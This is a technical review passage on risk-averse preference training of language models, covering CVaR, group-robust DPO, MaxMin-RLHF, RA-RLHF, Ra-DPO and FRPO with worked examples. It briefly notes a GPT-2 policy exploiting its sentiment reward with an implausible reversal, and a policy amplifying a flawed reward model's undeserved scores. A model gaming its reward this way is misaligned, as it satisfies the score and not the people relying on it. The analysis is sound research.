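For the ten losses used earlier, CVaR at $a = 0.2$ limits the average loss of any group of two or more prompts to 1.90. The mean loss of 0.60, which is CVaR at $a = 1$, limits the average for a group of two to 3.00. For a single prompt, CVaR at $a = 0.2$ gives a limit of 3.80, and the version that includes the threshold gives 3.20. The largest loss is 2.60.

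The bound holds for all groups at once, including overlapping ones and combinations that nobody would think to record in a survey. But $g$ is a group's share of the training data, so a community that makes up 5% of a product's users but supplies 0.5% of its preference pairs has $g = 0.005$. At $a = 0.1$, its average loss could be 20 times the CVaR.

Even with the guarantee, one group may have an average loss of 1.90 while another has 0.10. The bound can also be high. In the running example, group A (80% of annotators) mostly prefers response 1 and group B (20%) mostly prefers response 2. Minimising CVaR over individual labels at $a = 0.2$ leaves the model's probability $p$ for response 1 at 0.50, with a CVaR of 0.69. Every group with at least a fifth of the labels then has a loss of at most 0.69, but a model that had learned nothing would give every group that same loss. At $a = 0.6$, $p$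 is 0.60 and the CVaR is 0.67. The bound for group B is then three times the CVaR, or 2.02, although its actual loss is 0.84.

The bound is so weak here because it must hold for every collection of labels of the given size. One such collection consists of the labels that favoured response 2, and no single $p$ can fit both those labels and the rest well. Protecting a few known groups is a much weaker requirement.

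### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the data records a group for each comparison. The group can be a country or a company team, or a kind of prompt such as mathematics questions. They write the group's name into the prompt and train the policy to minimise the worst-group loss, the largest of the groups' average losses $\mathcal{L}_g$:

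$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\,\max_{w}\,\sum_g w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta), \qquad w_g\ge0,\quad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

The two forms are equal because the best choice of weights for an adversary is to put everything on the worst group. The second form is easier to train, since the weights can move gradually. With $N$ pairs in total and $N_g$ from group $g$, each round has four steps:

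1. Draw a pair from the data, so that group $g$ comes up with probability $N_g/N$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair's loss, scaled by $w_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being sampled less often. After many rounds, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of its total loss so far. These weights have the same form as the entropic weights, except that the losses accumulate. A group that stays slightly worse off than the others therefore keeps gaining weight until the policy improves on it.

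In the two-group example, suppose the weights start equal, $p$ is 0.76 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The average losses are 0.39 for A and 1.20 for B. One round raises B's weight from 50% to 60%, and a second would raise it to 69% if $p$ stayed fixed, but $p$ falls as B gains weight. The process settles at $p = 0.50$, where the losses are equal, with a weight of 57% on B.

The description of the algorithm gives the DPO loss as $\log\sigma(\cdot)$, omitting the minus sign that the convergence proof includes. If someone implemented the algorithm as printed, the second step would move weight towards the groups that the policy already serves best.

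Ramesh and colleagues also prove that the result depends on where in training one takes the worst case over groups. If one keeps the reward model as it is and trains the policy to maximise the KL-penalised reward of the worst group, the ordinary KL-penalised solution is still optimal. Each prompt contains the group's name, so a fully flexible policy can give every group its own best answer without any trade-off between groups, just as with risk over prompts.

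The convergence guarantee covers policies whose log probabilities are linear in known features, as when a developer trains only a model's last layer. If the weights are averaged over the whole run of $T$ rounds, the gap between their worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound on this gap also grows with the square root of $N/\min_g N_g$, the total amount of data divided by the smallest group's amount. If the smallest group has 1% of the data instead of 10%, reaching the same bound takes about ten times as many rounds.

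### Experiments on synthetic groups and national opinions

The synthetic tests had two groups with opposed rewards and 300 preference pairs. Ramesh and colleagues compared their robust method with ordinary DPO, ordinary IPO, and importance sampling, a simpler remedy that weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, importance sampling did almost as well as the robust method, and in one variant exactly as well. The robust method had a clear advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, because weights based on size cannot correct for that difference.

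A lower worst-group loss did not always mean better choices. In some variants, GR-IPO, the version with the IPO loss, had the lowest worst-group validation loss of the IPO methods but a larger worst-group reward error than ordinary IPO. The reward error is the true reward a group loses by taking the model's top-ranked action.

The test on real opinions used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. It covered five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The country's most popular answer served as the preferred response, and another answer chosen at random served as the rejected one. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was then fine-tuned with IPO and with GR-IPO, using five random seeds.

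Of the two methods, GR-IPO had the lower worst-country loss, the higher worst-country accuracy and the smaller gaps between countries. The paper shows these results only as plots, so the values can only be read approximately. Under both methods, the worst country's loss is between roughly 1,400 and 2,200, compared with 2,500 for a policy identical to the reference, and the worst country's accuracy is between roughly 65% and 80%. The paper plots each country's loss but doesn't report the average over the five, so this experiment gives little evidence of how much protecting the worst-off country worsened the average.

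Training put most of the weight on groups 2 and 5, on which the model was already less accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, so giving smaller groups more weight would have lowered Japan's weight when it needed to be raised.

Some features of the experiment limit the conclusions it supports. The test set held a tenth of the questions, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan, so a single question can move a country's accuracy by one to three percentage points. After separate tuning, GR-IPO also used twice the learning rate of IPO, which may explain part of the gain. Since every prompt names the country, the model never had to produce one answer for people who disagree. People who chose a less popular answer within their country appear only as the source of rejected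 responses.

Evidence of an average cost comes from another synthetic test. It uses a mixed objective,

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g + \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g,$$

where the $\mu_g$ are fixed weights. As Ramesh and colleagues raised $\chi$ from 0, which is importance sampling, to 1, which is GR-IPO, the worst-group validation loss fell and the average validation loss rose. They describe this as a general property of worst-case methods and add that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

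### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst case to rewards instead of losses. They prove that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They then fit several reward models to the comparisons by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which reward model best fits each annotator's choices and refitting the models. They train the policy to maximise the lowest of these models' expected rewards, minus the KL penalty. They tested the method on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2-7B, and report that it works well where preferences differ.

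The procedure doesn't need the group labels that Group Robust Preference Optimization requires, because it infers the groups. It takes more compute, since it has to train several reward models and then run reinforcement learning. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive way to combine preferences after training, also describes the training as unstable when the objectives compete.

A more basic difficulty is that comparisons don't determine the constant that sets the zero point of each group's rewards. This is why the theorem by Shirali and colleagues excludes max-min. The two-group example shows how much the constant can matter. Group A's reward gap in favour of response 1 is 2.20, and group B's is −1.39. Suppose the policy gives response 1 with probability $s$ and there is no KL penalty. Five choices of the zero point all fit the same comparisons.

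| What counts as a reward of zero | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Best $s$ under max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 2, for both groups | $2.20s$ | $-1.39s$ | 0 |
| Each group's less preferred response | $2.20s$ | $1.39(1-s)$ | 0.39 |
| The average of the two responses | $1.10(2s-1)$ | $-0.69(2s-1)$ | 0.50 |
| Each group's preferred response | $-2.20(1-s)$ | $-1.39s$ | 0.61 |
| Response 1, for both groups | $-2.20(1-s)$ | $1.39(1-s)$ | 1 |

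Any policy from "always response 1" to "never response 1" can be the fairest, depending on where the zero point is set for each group's scores. A developer can pick a reasonable convention, such as scoring the reference policy's average response as zero for everyone, but this assumes something about how well off each group is to begin with. Using the worst-group loss avoids that assumption.

### What protection costs in the two-group example

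CVaR over the groups' average losses caps each group's weight, so it lies between the mean loss and the worst group's loss. The table gives results for the two-group example, where the model's input does not identify the user's group.

| Rule | Weight on B | $p$ | Loss for A | Loss for B | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 0.76 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| CVaR over groups, $a = 0.8$ | 25% | 0.725 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
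| CVaR over groups, $a = 0.5$ | 40% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Both groups count equally | 50% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Worst group | 57% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first steps away from the mean-loss solution reduce B's loss far more than they raise the mean loss. At $a = 0.8$, B's loss falls by 0.10 and the mean rises by only 0.003, a ratio of about 30. The ratio is about 7 over the whole move from the mean-loss solution to $a = 0.5$, and 1.8 from $a = 0.5$ to the worst-group solution. This pattern is general for smooth losses, because the mean loss is flat at its minimum and rises roughly with the square of the distance from it.

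Reducing $a$ below 0.35 changes nothing further. At that point the cap on B's weight reaches 57%, which is enough to equalise the losses.

With more than two groups, CVaR also differs from the mixed objective that Ramesh and colleagues tested. Their mixture gives all of its extra weight to the worst group. With ten equally large groups and $a = 0.3$, CVaR divides the weight among the worst three. This difference matters when one group has corrupt data. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, derive a CVaR-based rule for combining the gradients of several objectives and report that it is robust in adversarial federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and some are hostile. A pure worst-case rule would let one hostile device with a permanently high loss dominate the training, and a cap on weights prevents this.

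The cap also limits how much a small group can gain. A group with 1% of the data never gets more than 2% of the weight at $a = 0.5$. A developer who wants to protect such a group can give every group the same starting weight instead of weighting each by its share of the data, but the result then depends on how people are divided into groups. For example, splitting group A into four would reduce B's starting weight from a half to a fifth.

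A worst-group objective can also miss an available improvement. Suppose the prompt reveals the group, so the model can output 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The losses are then 0.33 and 0.50, the lowest possible for each group. But the worst-group loss is 0.50 for any loss up to 0.50 for A, so the objective doesn't reward reducing A's loss to 0.33. In Hu and colleagues' terms, a worst-group solution is always weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would improve every group. But it may not be Pareto optimal, because a change might still improve one group without hurting another. CVaR with $a = 0.5$ avoids the problem in this example because A always has at least 60% of the weight.

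### How a study can report no cost

In the table, every departure from the mean rule raises the mean loss. This is true by definition. If $\theta_{\text{mean}}$ is the exact minimiser of the mean training loss, and $\theta_{\text{risk}}$ minimises any other objective over the same policies and the same data, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{\text{risk}})] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{\text{mean}})].$$

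For CVaR there is also an upper limit. The mean never exceeds the CVaR, and $\theta_{\text{risk}}$ has the lowest CVaR available, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{\text{risk}})] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_a(L(\theta_{\text{risk}})) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_a(L(\theta_{\text{mean}})).$$

In the two-group example with $a = 0.5$, the policy trained on the mean has a group-level CVaR of 0.71 and a mean loss of 0.55. Training on CVaR instead can therefore raise the mean loss by at most 0.16, and here it raises it by 0.04. A developer can compute this limit from an ordinary training run before trying any risk measure.

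Studies nevertheless report robust methods whose average performance matches or beats that of a baseline trained on the average loss. These results don't contradict the inequality, which applies only to the mean of the training loss, measured on the training data at the exact minimum.

Studies that find no decline in average performance usually measure something other than the training loss. In the two-group example, the mean rule and CVaR at $a = 0.5$ both give response 1 a probability above one half, so both predict 76% of the labels correctly. Switching from the mean rule to CVaR raises log loss by 8%, but a study that reported only accuracy would miss this. Win rates according to an AI judge and scores on public benchmarks are even less closely related to the training loss, and KLDPO's gains in instruction following and mathematics were on measures of this kind.

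The result can also come from testing on data that the model did not train on. A policy that overfits the training pairs may have the lowest training loss but a higher test loss than one trained with different weights on those pairs. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' synthetic variants, ordinary DPO overfitted and the robust version did better, but with IPO it was the robust version that overfitted. So worst-case training does not always generalise better. A method that gives hard cases extra weight does have an advantage when they are more common in the test data than in the training data.

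The mean-trained baseline may also have stopped well short of the minimum mean loss, since fine-tuning runs are short and teams choose learning rates and stopping points by trial. A risk measure changes the size of the gradients as well as their direction, so it can act like a higher learning rate and may happen to get closer to that minimum in the same number of steps. A fair comparison needs equally careful tuning for both objectives, and ideally a report of the mean training loss at the end of each run.

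Only one explanation removes the conflict, which is that the model has enough capacity and information to serve all strata. The same policy then minimises the mean and every group's loss. With the group named in the prompt, the example's losses of 0.33 and 0.50 have a mean of 0.36, far below 0.55, the lowest mean a single $p$ can achieve. Protection then doesn't raise the mean loss at the optimum, but minimising the mean would also lead to the same policy, given enough training.

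If an improvement that doesn't lower the average comes from capacity, a developer can expect it to persist in other settings, but if it comes from a badly tuned baseline, it will disappear once somebody tunes that baseline.

### Should the worst-off group come first?

When the conflict is real, someone has to decide how much A should give up for B. In the example, the worst-group solution is the same policy as a weighted average with 57% of the weight on B. B has only a fifth of the people, so each member of B counts 5.3 times as much as a member of A. Under CVaR with $a = 0.5$, the ratio is 2.7. The dispute is about whether people should have unequal weights, and whether those weights should depend on their losses.

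Shirali and colleagues take the utilitarian position that every person should have equal weight, and write that unequal weights need strong justification. One argument for equal weights is that if people know the sizes of the groups but not which one they will belong to, those who want the lowest expected loss will choose the mean. This argument is strongest near the worst-group end of the table. Going from $a = 0.5$ to the worst-group solution raises the loss of each member of A by 0.17 and lowers that of each member of B by 0.18, and A has four times as many members.

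Ordinary training does not follow this position exactly, though, as the example of long and short summaries showed. Shirali and colleagues also give a real example from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. The answer with the highest average reward was "not at all likely". The answer with the highest Borda score, which DPO's ranking follows, was only the second or third choice of each group, and a modest change in how often each alternative appeared changed the Borda winner. They also show that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, so a utilitarian developer needs information about annotators as much as an egalitarian one does.

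One reason to put the worst-off first is that gains and losses fall on different people. B's members bear a loss of 1.20 so that A's can have a loss of 0.39, and nothing compensates them. If the same people are in the minority on many prompts, they get a consistently worse product, which doesn't show up in an average over prompts and people. The imagined person who doesn't know their group might also want insurance against ending up in B. If they would accept a slightly higher expected loss for it, they would choose a risk measure such as CVaR over the mean.

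*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a limited budget of human labels among people when an AI model supplies the remaining labels and predicts some people's preferences better than others'. It proves that maximising average accuracy can leave one group far below a minimum standard, even when the budget would be enough to meet every group's standard. It also proves that some set of fixed group weights meets all the standards. A developer who can specify each group's minimum standard can therefore use a weighted average instead of a worst-case rule, provided that someone finds the right weights.

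Ding and colleagues' objective has a setting $\rho$ that runs from the plain average, at $\rho = 1$, towards max-min as $\rho$ becomes very negative. In the experiments with $\rho = -5$, a person whose preferences the labels represent with a score of 0.6 gets about four times the weight of a person with a score of 0.9. Ding and colleagues distinguish this extra weight for poorly represented people from extra weight for the users an application is meant to serve. A tutoring system might favour students who want guided questions over those who want short answers, whether or not the model already represents them well. A risk measure provides only the first kind of extra weight, because it depends only on losses.

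In simulations of the method on synthetic personas, human labels for 20% of comparisons, chosen to favour a designated group and poorly represented people, recovered 75–86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on only AI labels and training on only true ones. Better labels are an attractive protection because they need not make anyone worse off, except those who would otherwise have had the labelling budget. But they help only with errors about what people want. In the two-group example, the model already predicts B's preferences correctly, so more accurate labels would not resolve the conflict between the groups.

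Whether a group's dissent should gain weight depends on what the group disagrees about. Halpern and colleagues contrast treating disagreement as noise around a shared truth with treating it as a sign that people hold different values. For questions about religion or politics, the second view is usually right, and there is a good case for giving the minority more weight. If the question is whether a vaccine is safe, a group that prefers the false answer has a high loss, and worst-group training would move the model towards that answer. The same would happen with a group that prefers responses that demean another group, or one whose labels are simply wrong. Shirali and colleagues accept that a widely shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual preferences. A developer therefore has to decide which groups are entitled to protection, and on which prompts, because this can't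 be determined from the losses.

Even where dissent is legitimate, the worst-group loss is a crude measure of it. With two responses and two groups that lean in opposite directions, the solution is always $p = 0.50$, regardless of the groups' sizes or the strength of their preferences. It would still be 0.50 if A preferred response 1 with probability 0.90 and B, making up only 1% of annotators, preferred response 2 with probability 0.51. A nearly indifferent group has a high loss under any policy because its own members disagree, and the rule doesn't separate this unavoidable loss from loss that a different policy could reduce.

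One remedy is to subtract each group's unavoidable loss first and then minimise the largest excess. In the original example, this gives $p = 0.56$ and an excess of 0.28 for both groups. For the nearly indifferent version of B, it gives $p = 0.71$, so a group with a weak preference now has less influence than one with a strong preference. Group size still does not affect the result, and the developer has to estimate how much the members of each group disagree. That requires several annotators from the same group to judge the same pair, which most preference datasets do not provide.

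## What changes when the risk is over the model's own rewards?

Worst-group training reweights comparisons that people have already made. When the risk is over the model's own rewards, the worst 10% consists of the policy's lowest-reward outputs, so training can make bad outputs rarer as well as give them more weight.

### One prompt with fixed rewards

Take a single prompt whose possible responses have fixed rewards $r(y)$. Suppose the developer wants to maximise the mean reward over the policy's worst fraction $a$ of responses, minus the usual KL penalty. In terms of rewards, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns this into

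$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{q}\;\Big\{\,q - \frac1a\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\max(q-r(y),0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

For a given threshold $q$, this is the objective that DPO starts from, with each reward replaced by minus its shortfall below $q$, divided by $a$. The best policy therefore has the familiar form

$$\pi_q(y) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\max(q-r(y),0)}{a\,\beta}\Big).$$

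Responses at or above the threshold keep their relative frequencies from the reference policy, and those below it become rarer the further they fall short. Substituting this policy back into the objective gives $V(q) = q + \beta\log Z(q)$, so we can find the best policy by searching over $q$ alone.

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, $\beta = 1$ and $a = 0.5$. The best threshold is then 3.

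| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 3 | Mean reward | Mean of worst half | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best for the mean | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 | 2.65 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Best for CVaR | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.980 | 2.96 | 2.91 | 0.99 |

No response scores above 3, so the exponent is $(r-3)/(a\beta)$ for all of them and the constant cancels. This leaves the ordinary solution with $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 1, so risk aversion acts here like a weaker KL penalty. The best response makes up more than half of the output, so both poor responses lie entirely in the worst half, where their probability counts double. Entropic DPO over individual labels was instead equivalent to a stronger KL penalty.

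The average reward rises too, from 2.65 to 2.96. This is consistent with the rule that a risk measure cannot improve the average training objective, because that objective includes the KL penalty. After subtracting the penalty, the average falls from 2.07 to 1.97, a decline that would be missed if only rewards were reported.

The extra distance from the reference policy matters if the reward model is wrong. If the response that scores 3 does so only because of a flaw in the reward model, the risk-averse policy gives that response 98% of the time instead of 84%. CVaR guards against low scores but doesn't correct undeserved high ones.

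As the KL penalty gets stronger, the solution changes abruptly just above $\beta = 4$. At $\beta = 5$ the best threshold has dropped to 1, and the policy gives the responses scoring 1 and 3 each 37% of the time. Training on the mean would give the best response 45% of the time. The risk-averse policy now has a lower average reward (1.50 against 1.65), and even its worst half is very slightly worse (0.50 against 0.51). It is still the better solution to the stated problem because it stays closer to the reference.

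### The second optimum

The objective is not jointly concave in $q$ and the policy, because it multiplies each response's probability by a shortfall that depends on $q$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, $V(q)$ reaches 0.660 at $q = 1$, falls to 0.658 and then rises to 1.92 at $q = 3$. The peak at $q = 1$ is a much worse local optimum, where the policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.063, 0.468 and 0.468.

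Gradient ascent from the reference policy gets stuck there. At first, the worst half of the output contains only 0s and 1s. Training makes the 0s rarer and raises the other two responses equally, because a 3 counts the same as a 1 when the tail contains no 3s. While those two responses are equally common, the 0s and 1s together always make up more than half of the output, so the best response never enters the tail. Starting from the policy trained on the mean avoids this. That policy already gives the best response 84% of the time, so its worst half includes some 3s, and training can favor them over the 1s.

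This difficulty arises because the rewards are fixed and the policy changes their probabilities. CVaR of the loss is concave in those probabilities, so minimising it is generally not a convex problem. Rockafellar and Uryasev's guarantee covers a different case, in which CVaR is treated as a function of the losses and is convex.

The effect is clearest when rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the mean of its worst fraction $a$ is zero until $p$ exceeds $1-a$. With $a = 0.1$, a prompt provides no gradient whether the policy solves it 5% or 80% of the time.

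### RA-RLHF and its gradual schedule

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, introduce risk aversion slowly for this kind of reason. Their method, RA-RLHF, starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning on positive or non-toxic text, so good outputs are not too rare. Each iteration of reinforcement learning generates a batch of $B$ responses, scores them and updates the policy on the $B_0$ with the lowest scores. At first $B_0$ is the whole batch. After $i_0$ iterations it shrinks at a constant rate:

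$$B_0 = \Big\lceil B\cdot\max\big(a,\;1-K(i-i_0)\big)\Big\rceil,\qquad K = \frac{1-a}{\lceil\rho M\rceil - i_0},$$

where $i$ is the current iteration, $M$ is the total number and $\rho$ is the point in training at which the batch reaches its final size.

In the film review task, the settings were $B = 128$, $M = 194$, $i_0 = 30$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $a = 0.4$. The update therefore used all 128 responses for the first 30 iterations, then gradually fewer until it reached 52 at iteration 185. The label "CVaR at 40%" accurately describes only about the last ten iterations, when the model trained on the worst 40% of responses. Over the whole run, the average update used 73% of the batch.

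RA-RLHF ranks all the responses in a batch together, one per sampled prompt, so a response can rank low because its prompt is hard rather than because the response is bad. Suppose half of the prompts open with an angry complaint, and every continuation of these scores between −2 and −1. The other half are neutral, and the policy usually scores 2 on them but occasionally scores 0. The worst half of the batch then contains every response to the angry prompts, even the best ones, and none of the failures on the neutral prompts, so on such data RA-RLHF mostly trains on hard prompts.

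The researchers tested this with GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. In one task, it completed film reviews from IMDB, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. In two others, it continued comments from Wikipedia discussion pages (Jigsaw) or passages from the web (RealToxicityPrompts), and a classifier rewarded non-toxic text. The table gives average scores on the tail, where higher is better, with standard deviations over three training runs.

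| Task | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB sentiment | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw, non-toxicity | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The sentiment gain is the largest but also the least certain, because results varied so much between runs. The toxicity gains are smaller but far exceed the variation between runs.

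"Tail" here means the prompts with the lowest scores, such as review openings that the classifier scored at −2.5 or below. The figures are averages over the responses to those prompts, so they show that the policy does better on difficult openings, but not whether its rare bad outputs became less frequent on any given prompt.

RA-RLHF also moved the model further from ordinary text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed set of human-written text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive reviews. In one sample output, after an opening that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the model continued that the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment score rewards this reversal, even though it makes the review implausible.

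In a further test with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, RA-RLHF raised tail sentiment from −1.51 to −1.11, average sentiment from 1.01 to 1.24 and perplexity from 22.1 to 23.0. This was a single run on only 70% of the training data, and it used a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model, as the reference policy to save memory.

One would expect a weaker KL penalty to raise both average reward and perplexity. Both also rose when Chaudhary and colleagues reduced $a$ from 0.4 to 0.2 on IMDB, with the average reward over 5,000 test samples going from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. If focusing on the tail had required sacrificing the other prompts, the average reward should have fallen. RA-RLHF adjusts $\beta$ to keep the KL divergence near a target, but it measures the divergence only on the selected responses, so drift on the others may go unnoticed. Comparing RA-RLHF with an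 ordinary RLHF run that moves equally far from the reference would show how much of the benefit comes from focusing on the tail.

These results are early evidence from small models with simple classifiers as rewards. They make it plausible that training on low scores helps on hard prompts, but they provide little evidence about rare failures in a modern assistant.

### One policy for many tail fractions

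RA-RLHF needs a new training run for each value of the tail fraction $a$. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes a policy that takes $a$ as an extra input, so a developer can change it after training. During training, the algorithm draws a value of $a$ with each prompt and samples several responses. A second network predicts the reward threshold for each combination of prompt and $a$. Its prediction rises when less than a fraction $a$ of the sampled rewards fall below it, and drops when more do. Because each prompt has its own threshold, an easy prompt's failures can count as part of the tail even if they score higher than a hard prompt's typical answers.

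The preferred version stores five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a small network sets how they are mixed for a given $a$. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this adds 1% to the parameter count and takes 8% longer to train than RA-RLHF at one fixed level.

The objective differs from the one at the start of this section in an important detail. It puts the KL penalty inside the CVaR, so the tail consists of responses with a low penalised reward,

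$$G(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

With this change, the ordinary RLHF solution for a single prompt maximises CVaR at every tail fraction $a$, so the best policy no longer depends on $a$. The mean of the worst part of $G$ cannot exceed the overall mean of $G$, which is the ordinary RLHF objective. At the ordinary solution, $G$ has the same value for every response (2.07 in the three-response example), so the two means are equal.

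If the policy were fully flexible and training found the exact optimum, changing the risk setting would have no effect. Any differences must come from limited capacity, incomplete training or approximations in the algorithm, much as with IPO when the risk is over prompts. A 70-million-parameter model has many of these limits.

The researchers trained the policy at tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. Each figure in the table is the mean score of the worst 20% or 80% of outputs. The harmlessness scores come from a model that rates harmfulness across 19 categories, and the sentiment scores are probabilities that a film review is positive.

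| Policy | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at $a = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at $a = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested $a$ | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Blend of two RA-RLHF policies' outputs | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Single conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

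The conditioned policy performs nearly as well as a separate policy for each level, and clearly better than blending the outputs of two fixed policies. The paper reports comparable performance on larger models of up to 8 billion parameters. When another language model judged the safety of the outputs, it preferred the separate policies' outputs in 52–56% of comparisons, so sharing one model slightly reduced judged safety.

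Developers may not need an adjustable risk level. On harmlessness, the policy trained on the worst 10% comes within 0.1 of the policy trained for each tested level, including the worst 80%, so a developer could use the cautious policy everywhere. On sentiment, it falls further behind at the 80% level (0.79 against 0.91). This suggests a trade-off, but the standard deviations are about 0.25 over five runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

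The paper leaves open how a developer should choose $a$ for a particular use. It also warns that somebody could set $a$ to make a model less careful, and recommends fixing a permitted range and logging the values chosen.

### Ra-DPO and drift at each token

In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address a different risk, that a model may move too far from its reference and lose abilities it had. They argue that a penalty on the average divergence can miss this, because a response is written one token at a time and a large shift at a few positions can have little effect on the average.

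Their derivation starts with a nested risk measure, which applies a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk again at every token to the value of what may follow. In the final loss, what remains of this is a measure of drift along a response,

$$D(y) = \sum_{t}\;\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $z$ is a possible next token and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. If $\Phi$ is the mean, each term is the KL divergence at that position, and the method reduces to an earlier one called TDPO.

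Suppose the reference model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and training changes these to 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005. The KL divergence, which is the mean log ratio of reference to trained probability under the reference, is 0.21. CVaR over the worst 10% of tokens under the reference is 3.0, the log ratio of the third token alone, so it would penalise this shift much more heavily.

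This holds only if CVaR takes the upper tail. The paper first requires $\Phi$ to be concave, the convention for gains, which would select the lower tail. It later describes CVaR as convex. The lower tail contains tokens that training made more likely. In the example, the lower-tail value is −0.18, so a developer using it would see no drift to penalise.

Ra-DPO adds $\beta D(y_w)$ to DPO's margin between the preferred and rejected responses and subtracts $\beta D(y_l)$. Training therefore discourages drift along the rejected response but rewards it along the preferred one. A second version, Ra-DPO₂, removes that reward by blocking the gradient through $D(y_w)$.

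Zhang and colleagues tested their method on film reviews and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained with it usually drifted less than those trained with TDPO and predicted preferences about as well or better. In a comparison of response quality on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Ra-DPO₂ won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 52.2% and 53.0% for the two versions of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO.

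The paper names two different opponents for these comparisons. The table's caption and part of the discussion name a preview version of GPT-4, while the description of the set-up names a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from the Open Assistant project. The Pythia model is far more plausible, since the dialogue models had at most 2.8 billion parameters. In either case, the method limits sudden changes in the trained model's word choices. A harmful response that was already common under the reference policy would add nothing to the method's risk term.

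### Robustness to later fine-tuning

Models are often fine-tuned further after preference training, which can weaken what they learned, including their refusal of harmful requests. To guard against this, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, look for a policy $\pi$ whose reward stays high even if later fine-tuning turns it into the lowest-reward policy $Q$ within an average KL distance $\rho$.

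This is the adversary from the dual form of entropic risk, except that it reweights the model's responses instead of the training data. With the reward in place of the loss, the worst outcome is

$$\min_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim Q}[r] = \sup_{\lambda>0}\left\{-\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}\big]\right] - \frac{\rho}{\lambda}\right\}.$$

The researchers fix $\lambda$ in advance, which leaves the entropic risk over responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Their $\lambda$ is the inverse of the one used here. The KL penalty towards the original reference policy stays outside the entropic risk. Their algorithm, FRPO, modifies GRPO and needs no extra computation.

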